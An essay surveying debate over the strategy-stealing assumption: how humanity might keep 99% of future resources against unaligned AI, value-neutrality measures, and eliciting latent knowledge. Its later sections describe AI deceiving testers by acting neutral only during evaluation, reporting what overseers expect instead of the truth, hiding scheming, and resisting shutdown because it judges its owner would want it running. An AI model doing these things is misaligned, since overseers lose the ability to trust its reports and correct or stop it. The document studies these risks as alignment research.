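People can keep their share of influence without deciding now what the future should contain. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving futures in which humanity survives, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argued that people should assume they have almost no idea what the best achievable futures look like, and that committing to one vision today would be a great mistake.

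The goal is also modest. It doesn't require humans to defeat every rival or put anyone in charge of the world, so fewer people have reason to resist it.

Losing 1% looks bearable. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares humanity to an investor who puts half of their money into a Ponzi scheme and still has the other half. If humanity lost half its power, it could still achieve half of the future's potential value, which would be a terrible loss but, according to the essay, not an existential catastrophe. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. If an unaligned AI took 1% of them, it would have 200 million and humans would have the other 19.8 billion.

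### Whose share?

If shares within humanity also stayed fixed, today's distribution of wealth would lead to a very strange distribution of galaxies. If the world's wealth is $500 trillion, a billionaire would end up with about 40,000 galaxies, someone with $10,000 in savings would get two fifths of a galaxy, and someone with no assets would get nothing.

The assumption doesn't require this, because it concerns the division between humans and AI. Humans could redistribute their 99% at any time, and the billionaire could give away 99% of those galaxies and still have 400. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay in the series, gives a reason to expect some generosity. People's selfish wants are usually satisfied sooner than their wish to do good, so someone with even a weak wish to do good could give away most of a large enough fortune.

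The amount that the very rich give away today isn't encouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish desires, such as owning more galaxies than a rival, may also never be satisfied. People without assets would be safer if redistribution came before the competition for influence, while they still had votes and labour to bargain with.

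Even an equal division of influence among everyone alive would leave out future generations, animals and any digital minds that can be harmed. Forethought points out that people who suffered discrimination won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do this, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Future people can't complain about decisions that prevent them from existing. Developers could design digital minds to enjoy their servitude, so that they never complained.

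Giving digital minds a share of their own might not solve the problem. If they had full voting rights and multiplied quickly, they could soon outvote humans. People who think human values are distinctively important would see that as a disaster, while others would find it just as wrong to treat such minds as property.

The best reply is that people who care about those without a share can act for them. If most owners of digital workers were indifferent to the workers' welfare, and improving it cost little, a minority who cared could pay these owners to improve it. But that minority must own something to pay with, which is less likely when ownership is concentrated, because a small group of owners may include nobody who cares.

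### Whether value is proportional to resources

Having half the power is half as good only if each galaxy adds as much value as the last. Someone who wants a long, happy life for themselves and their family might be fully satisfied with a tiny fraction of one galaxy, but someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would always want more.

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future by comparing it with a gamble. A future has half the value of the best achievable one if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best one and extinction. The table applies this measure to three kinds of values. In the table, satiable values are fully satisfied by a tenth of the available resources, linear values rise in proportion to resources, and the values in the last column rise with the square of resources.

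| What humans get | Satiable values | Linear values | Value rises with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of resources for certain | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| A 99% chance of everything, otherwise nothing | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Half of resources for certain | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| A 50% chance of everything, otherwise nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Christiano argues that humans can keep 99% on average, which is true of both of the first two rows. Only people with linear values should be indifferent between them. For everyone else, it matters a great deal whether they lose 1% of the universe or face a 1% chance of losing everything. If losing everything includes being killed, a 1% chance means 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, whereas losing 200 million distant galaxies might not hurt any of them.

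Satiable values seem closer to how people feel. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people with hardly any suffering. If it occupied only the solar system, someone with linear values would trade it for a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction, which most people would find mad.

But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even values with an upper limit often behave like linear ones. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, everything humans could do adds only a little to the total. Over such a small range, even a curve that eventually flattens out is almost straight, so each new galaxy would count about as much as the last. To avoid this conclusion, a person has to care specifically about the difference humanity makes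 and think the value of that difference has a fairly low limit.

They consider values that rise faster than resources very implausible. But in Dai's example of merging black holes, physics alone could make value rise that way. Someone could value every computation equally, and twice the matter would still support four times as much computation if the limit is a black hole's capacity for waste heat.

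In that case, 99 human groups that each kept 1% of the matter would produce a total of 99 × 0.01², or about 1%, of the value that a single owner of everything could. If they pooled their matter, they could produce 98%. The AI, with the remaining 1% of the matter, would produce only 0.01%. The separate groups would therefore still have 99% of all the value produced, even though almost all the possible value would be lost. A proportional share is a poor goal in such a world unless the groups also pool what they have.

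### Whether humans would use their share well

Humans keeping influence is different from good values keeping influence, though the argument so far has treated them as the same. Humans might keep every galaxy and fill them with factory farms. Or they might lose control to AI systems that nobody had aligned, but that came to hold good values and ran an excellent society. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that AI systems could in principle bring about a near-best future. The AI in Christiano's example, which wants only paperclips, would not, so in that case human control is a reasonable stand-in for good values, though it doesn't guarantee them.

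MacAskill thinks humanity could lose more value by making poor use of the future than through a near-term catastrophe, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. In his illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and if it does, the future reaches 10% of the best achievable value. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of that value. Making every future without a catastrophe as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%.

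The same arithmetic applies to shares if value is linear in resources. If humans use their resources only 10% as well as they could, raising their share from 99% to 100% adds a tenth of a percentage point of the maximum possible value. Improving their use of resources from 10% to 11% adds about ten times as much.

The 10% figure is roughly MacAskill's own estimate. According to Forethought, he once put the expected value of a future in which humanity survives below 1% of its potential, raised this to about 10%, and then settled on 5–10%. The estimate is low partly because a single mistake could ruin an otherwise wonderful future. People might be rich and free but mistreat digital minds, or they might seek pleasure when knowledge and friendship matter more, or the reverse.

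Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by scoring a future from 0 to 1 on each thing that matters and multiplying the scores. A future that scores 0.8 on each of five things is worth only 0.33. If the five scores are random and independent, the average future is worth 0.03, and even a future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034.

This toy model probably exaggerates how rare good futures are, because it treats the scores as independent. A society wise enough to get one question right is more likely to get the next one right. But the model also can't represent futures worse than extinction, since none of the scores can be negative.

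One reply is that flexible influence gives people time to find their mistakes. MacAskill himself wants something similar, which he calls "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that is. He suggests that society would need to keep many possible futures open, keep the risk of catastrophe very low, make room for many moral views, and make decisions carefully. A proportional share helps keep futures open, but the other conditions depend on how people use that share.

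Forethought doubts that more time to think will lead people to agree. People whose views are close now may end up disagreeing widely, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot may be close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there aren't, people who start with different intuitions have no particular reason to reach the same conclusions. Many may also not want to act on the conclusions they would reach. For example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that years of ethical study would persuade them to spend the money on strangers, and still buy the present.

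Forethought is more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people would be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and a small group wants as many happy lives as possible. If the small group takes all the other galaxies, both get almost everything they want. Trade helps less when two groups have linear values but want different things. A group with a tenth of humanity's resources might then consider only about 10% of the future well used, even though humans had kept 99% of it.

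Dai worried that learning could also come too late, because people have to make some very important decisions before they have done much thinking, however many years that thinking takes. In some bargains, whoever commits first gets better terms, and a side that works out what the other will do before committing may have to give in. Finnveden answered that only thinking about such bargains would bring those decisions closer, so humans could, for example, let their AI improve the cooling of its computers and leave the bargains until later. But he acknowledged that competing with other AIs might itself teach the humans' AI something relevant to the bargains.

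### What a small unaligned share could do

An AI that makes paperclips merely wastes its 1%, because paperclips don't suffer. The loss could be greater if the AI filled its galaxies with miserable minds, which it might do even if it weren't cruel. Dai suggested that the most efficient way for an unaligned AI to gain resources might involve large numbers of programs that suffer, a strategy humans would refuse to copy.

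How much this matters depends on how people weigh suffering against happiness. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things deserve 4 to 10 times as much weight as good ones. If humans used their 99% perfectly and the AI used its 1% to produce suffering just as efficiently, the total would be 99 − 4 = 95 at the lower weight and 99 − 10 = 89 at the higher. The suffering would outweigh the good only if the weight were above 99.

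That calculation subtracts the bad from the good directly. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it may be more natural to add them up separately, with a limit on how much each can count. Suppose a utopia around one star is worth half of the highest possible value, and equal misery around one star is equally bad. Then one miserable star system would subtract half of that highest value, even if every other star in the 20 billion galaxies had a utopia. With 200 million miserable galaxies, the bad would cancel out nearly all the good.

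Subtracting misery directly from happiness also has odd results if value has a low upper limit. A million galaxies of happiness and a million of misery would together be worth nothing, but adding one star system of happy people would make this a mostly great future. Neither method is obviously right, so it would be unwise to assume that 1% of the universe can account for only 1% of the harm.

Humans could pay the AI to avoid causing suffering. If painless methods reduced its output by 1%, compensating it would take about 0.01% of the universe's resources. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues more generally that people who want to reduce suffering can gain more from such bargains than from fighting for total control. But paying for restraint also rewards anyone who threatens to cause suffering. These payments would also cover only the AI's share, and a human who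 owned 1% of the universe could be just as cruel.

### Whether to aim for more

A majority might do better by preventing unaligned AI from getting any share. Dai said this could happen if a single group gained enough of an advantage to take over the world, or if governments acted together.

If the assumption held, preventing unaligned AI would gain humans little. Suppose a world authority could rule out unaligned AI but had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent and worthless tyranny. Humans with linear values would expect 95% of the future with the authority and 99% without it. The authority would be a good choice only if they expected to keep less than 95% by competing, or if a small unaligned share would do disproportionate harm. Less drastic precautions, such as inspecting large data centres, could be worthwhile even if they saved only one percentage point. They would be worth more to people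 with satiable values if that point was a 1% chance of losing everything.

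## The assumption as a standard for designing AI

If humans compete with unaligned AI instead of preventing anyone from building it, they need AI that is good enough to compete. The strategy-stealing assumption suggests a standard for this AI, which is that the people using it can gain flexible influence at least as effectively as an unaligned AI with the same resources.

Used this way, the assumption is a requirement for designers to meet rather than a claim about the world. Dai thought the requirement was worth working towards only if people would get most of what they really want by keeping their influence, and if it wasn't too hard to meet. Christiano agreed that the research goal needed its own name.

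The standard is lower than it may sound. An AI that judged plans by how good they will be for humanity in a thousand years would have to know what is ultimately good, which its users don't know either. Under the standard, it only has to know which plan would leave its user in a stronger position next year. The user can decide later what that position is for. (The standard also ignores the user's character, so an AI that served a dictator well enough would pass.)

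### Two versions

In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, Hubinger (2019) proposed a way to check part of the standard. After Dai pointed out a confusion, Hubinger realised he had been switching between two questions. One is whether people's AI can match the strategies of other agents in the world. The other is whether a single AI, copied many times and put to work for people with different goals, would help some more than others.

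Whether an AI treats its users fairly is a separate question from whether it keeps up with unaligned rivals. An AI that helps everyone equally but works at half the speed of those rivals is fair, but all its users lose influence. An AI that makes money as fast as any rival but is bad at everything else keeps humans rich, but it gives little help to people who want something that is hard to buy.

Hubinger expected the two questions to have much the same answer in practice. He thought most early AGIs would have similar alignment properties, because copying an AI is easier than designing a new one. But the question about a single AI matters even if nobody builds an unaligned one. In his example, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has an AI that tries to do whatever he tells it but is much better at making Google money than at leaving the world in good shape. Pichai might give it a lot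 of power to increase profits, without realising that his other values would lose out. Competition from companies with similar AI might also leave him little choice.

### Measuring the difference

Hubinger called an AI *value-neutral* if it doesn't favour some goals over others. His 2019 measure looks at how much better each goal is achieved when the AI pursues it than when the AI does nothing. A value-neutral AI is one for which these gains have a small standard deviation, meaning they vary little from goal to goal.

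One reader noticed a problem with including goals that nothing can advance. An AI can make paperclips but not perpetual-motion machines, so if the set included both goals, even a perfectly fair AI would show a large spread in how well it advances them.

In December 2020 Hubinger published a definition that uses rankings instead of amounts. It works as follows.

1. Take a goal U and all the actions an AI could choose, with a fixed probability for each.
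2. Rank the actions by how well they serve U.
3. Find the smallest fraction q for which a random pick from the top q of the ranking serves U at least as well as the AI trained to pursue it.
4. Give the AI a score of −log₂ q for that goal. The score is in bits, and each extra bit halves the fraction.
5. Do this for every goal in a set Y, which should contain the values people might want an AI to pursue.

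The training method is compatible with strategy-stealing if the standard deviation of the scores is small. Rankings make scores for easy and difficult goals comparable, because being in the top thousandth of possible actions means the same for both.

Suppose a company's owner wants to raise this quarter's profit and to have real control of the company in ten years. She can read the profit in the accounts, but nobody can measure her future control today. The table gives scores for three possible AIs.

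| AI | Raising profit | Keeping her in control | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at both | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 |
| Good at profit only | 10 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| Poor at both | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |

The AI in the middle row finds profit plans as good as a random pick from the best 1 in 1,024, but its plans for keeping her in control are only as good as a random pick from the best 1 in 4. If she judges the AI by the company's accounts, she will probably trust it with more and more of the company.

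The AI in the bottom row passes Hubinger's test but would lose to an unaligned rival that scored 10 bits. A small spread therefore isn't enough to make an AI competitive, and designers would also have to check how high the scores are.

### Objections to the measure

The goal of building perpetual-motion machines is also a problem for the ranking. No action can produce one, so all actions tie and no smallest fraction exists. To fix this, Hubinger required that a pick from a smaller top fraction always give a better result on average. This requirement excludes impossible goals, but it also excludes any goal that people can satisfy completely, which may include many ordinary human wants.

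Another objection concerns Hubinger's suggestion that the first step give simple policies higher probability than complicated ones. A policy for pursuing a complicated goal may have to contain a long description of that goal, so an AI that was equally good at pursuing every goal could get different scores for different goals only because some take longer to describe. Hubinger agreed that the measure should correct for this.

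A deceptive AI might also behave neutrally during the test and differently afterwards. Hubinger replied that the test should examine the procedure the AI runs internally, not its output. He conceded that an AI could still cheat if it cared about what happened after the test, so developers would need some guarantee that it didn't.

Hubinger hoped that developers could separate an AI's method of finding plans from its goal, then check that the method is value-neutral and the goal acceptable. Some competitive strategies may be very hard to justify to a human supervisor, but if the AI could show that such a strategy was value-neutral, it could use the strategy without the usual review. One reader doubted that anyone could separate the two parts cleanly, or that a method could be value-neutral independently of the environment in which the AI uses it. Hubinger called for more work on several gaps,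 including how to test an AI across all the situations it will meet after release, which developers can't sample beforehand.

### Inaccessible information

The owner's AI may have information that she is losing control of her company, but training gives it no reliable reason to report this. Christiano later called this kind of knowledge *inaccessible information*. The table contrasts some things people can check with the things they care about.

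| What people can check | What they want to know |
|---|---|
| The balance on a bank statement | Who really controls the money |
| What a computer screen shows | Whether somebody has broken into the computer |
| Whether an argument convinces them | Whether the argument is correct |
| What Alice says | What Alice is thinking |

Christiano defines information as accessible if people can check it using other accessible information, or if the simplest model that correctly answers checkable questions would also output it. For example, a model that predicts tomorrow by accurately simulating physics might also predict next month. By contrast, a model that predicts what Alice will say may need a detailed representation of her thoughts, but it would need extra machinery to put that representation into words.

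Christiano traced this problem back to strategy-stealing. Suppose an unaligned AI has a plan, A, for making paperclips, and humans have an equally good plan, A*, for getting what they want. A* doesn't help them if they can't recognise it. If training can teach an AI that A leads to paperclips but can't get it to reveal that A* leads to human flourishing, the unaligned AI has an advantage.

He illustrated the disadvantage with a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves an easily checked number. It would use up everything it didn't measure. Its software would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, and it would get into trouble with regulators. He feared that people who relied on checkable measures would lose to more capable AI just as quickly.

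Inaccessible facts are dangerous only if people care about them, ignoring them is a competitive handicap, and some AI can use them to gain influence. Christiano thought the last condition was worryingly easy to meet, because a dangerous AI could pursue any long-term goal that training happened to give it, whereas humans specifically need to know how well things are really going for them. For example, an AI trained on rewards over 50 minutes could learn to pursue its total reward over the next 50 years.

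A reviewer of this argument was more pessimistic than Christiano and thought safety and performance probably conflict. If they do, a method for uncovering the hidden knowledge would either reduce performance or give attackers another vulnerability to exploit.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues published the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) first technical report, on how to get an AI to tell people what it knows. ARC calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge and considers it central to alignment.

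*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the report's distinction between a "direct translator", which reports what the AI knows, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence. Suppose the owner asks whether she still controls her company. Her AI has worked out that a manager secretly changed the voting rules, but the documents she can see look normal. A direct translator would tell her about the manager, while a human simulator would tell her that she is still in control.

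Both give the same answer whenever her evidence is good enough to reveal the truth, so training on those questions doesn't favor either one. When her evidence is misleading, training may even reward the human simulator. Christiano saw some hope in the fact that answering strategically takes slightly more work than just reporting the truth, since the AI has to find out what is true and then decide what to say. But he didn't know how to use this without giving up competitiveness.

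ARC studied the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a case where it would fail. The builder can't dismiss a case as unrealistic, because the method is supposed to work even in the worst case.

Experiments have been more encouraging. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites Mallen and Belrose, who found that simple programs called linear probes could read correct answers from a model's internal activity even when its output was wrong. Other researchers have trained separate models to interpret that activity. *Split Personality Training* instead adds a second personality to the model to examine the model's internal states and report what it finds.

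These results show that models can contain information that their outputs leave out. But researchers can confirm that a probe has found the right answer only if they can check it, and the owner needs help with questions whose answers she can't check.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to get past this limit by training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is. When using the model, developers tell it that its evaluator is ideal, hoping it will apply what it has learned about how an ideal evaluator would judge its work. This depends on the model extending the pattern to a better evaluator than any its trainers can provide, the kind of transfer Christiano called dicey.

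*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents can't be certain to produce an honest one, even if developers mark answers without error. Correct marking can still encourage honesty, because the paper also proves that sufficiently capable agents with enough information are honest exactly when their answers are true. The impossibility result doesn't rule out a high chance of success, or methods that favour honest agents in some other way. The paper suggests experiments that use models' internal workings as feedback, but offers no solution.

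ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave, which it hopes to use to detect and correct misalignment. Its executive director called this "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*. An explanation can't cover everything in a large network, so researchers have to choose what to include. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that they would have to reliably include any secret scheming, which may not affect the model's performance, without wasting effort on countless other details that don't affect performance either. In a comment on it, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that the answers were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting.

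### Respecting mistakes

Even an honest AI would have to decide what to do when its user is wrong. Suppose a user wants to sell her power station because she dislikes the manager, but her AI expects electricity to be the scarcest resource in ten years. The AI can warn her, but if it leaves her in control and she insists, it will sell the station. An unaligned AI would keep a power station it already owned, or buy hers.

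Mistakes like this made Dai doubt that a corrigible AI could match an ideal strategist with the same goals. He thought one such mistake was failing to understand a subtle strategy and therefore being unable to steal it. Unless someone could explain how an AI could be both corrigible and competitive, he saw no reason to assume by default that strategy-stealing would succeed.

Christiano's reply about what users would want on reflection covers the power station, since the owner would presumably want to keep it. But Dai and Issa Rice found his full phrase, "short-term preferences-on-reflection", hard to interpret. Rice listed six things that "short" and "long" might mean. Christiano replied that "short" referred to preferences about the near future and about the AI's next action, rather than some distant goal. "On reflection" meant that the person had thought for longer.

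Abram Demski then asked why the preferences should be about the near future at all. People who enjoy junk food avoid it mainly because of its later effects, so an AI that ignored those effects would offer them a lot of it. Christiano answered that he meant preferences about things like control, knowledge and resources, which people value largely for their later consequences.

Rice pointed out that people are supposed to change their minds when they reflect, so an AI that acts on what a user would want after reflection will often upset the present user. Christiano didn't expect this to be a problem if the AI understood people well enough to follow his discussion with Rice. He thought that if such an AI decided not to be corrigible, people should expect it to be right on average. He also acknowledged that any particular process of reflection could go wrong, for example by making someone selfish.

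Dai thought this was very different from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's original meaning of corrigibility, in which a corrigible AI lets its creators correct it or switch it off. An AI that concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its owner would on reflection want it to keep running might stop her from switching it off. Christiano said it might be worth making AI corrigible in every case as a safeguard, even where people wouldn't want this on reflection.

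Dai's objection applies again with that safeguard, because an AI that always obeys the switch will sometimes obey a mistaken command. The harm may be small if people rarely use the switch and let the AI manage everything else. But the AI still has to predict what people would want on reflection. When Dai asked whether those preferences might be inaccessible information, Christiano said yes. His reply to the objection therefore depends on solving the problem of latent knowledge, or a very similar one.

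### Is the idea useful?

A commenter on *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* admired Christiano's list of ways the assumption could fail, but would instead have concluded from it that the assumption is "more-or-less totally false" and that "we shouldn't waste our time thinking about it". Mowshowitz, in a review of Christiano's post, was also persuaded that the assumption is mostly false, because unaligned AI would have many advantages even under nearly ideal conditions. He still considered the post important, since many predictions rely on the assumption being either roughly true or false.

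Dai complained in 2026 that the idea had too much influence among AI safety researchers, given that technological races obviously aren't fixed-sum. Someone who agreed with him added that people often cite it as if it were a theorem, although even Christiano had been hesitant about it. The criticism is fair when people apply Taylor's theorem to AI without checking its conditions.

Another participant defended the idea as a baseline. In this person's experience, people who bring up strategy-stealing seldom take it for granted. They want to know why it would fail in a given situation and how much each reason matters. Only about two of Christiano's eleven failures arise because the total is not fixed, so Dai's objection does not apply to most of them.

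A baseline is easiest to use when a failure changes a number, such as the share of wealth that people invest or how fast that wealth grows. We can then calculate how far below 99% humans would end up, and whether the loss happens once or every year. A baseline is less useful for a surprise attack, because the result depends on whether the attack works, which is hard to predict from the attacker's 1% share.
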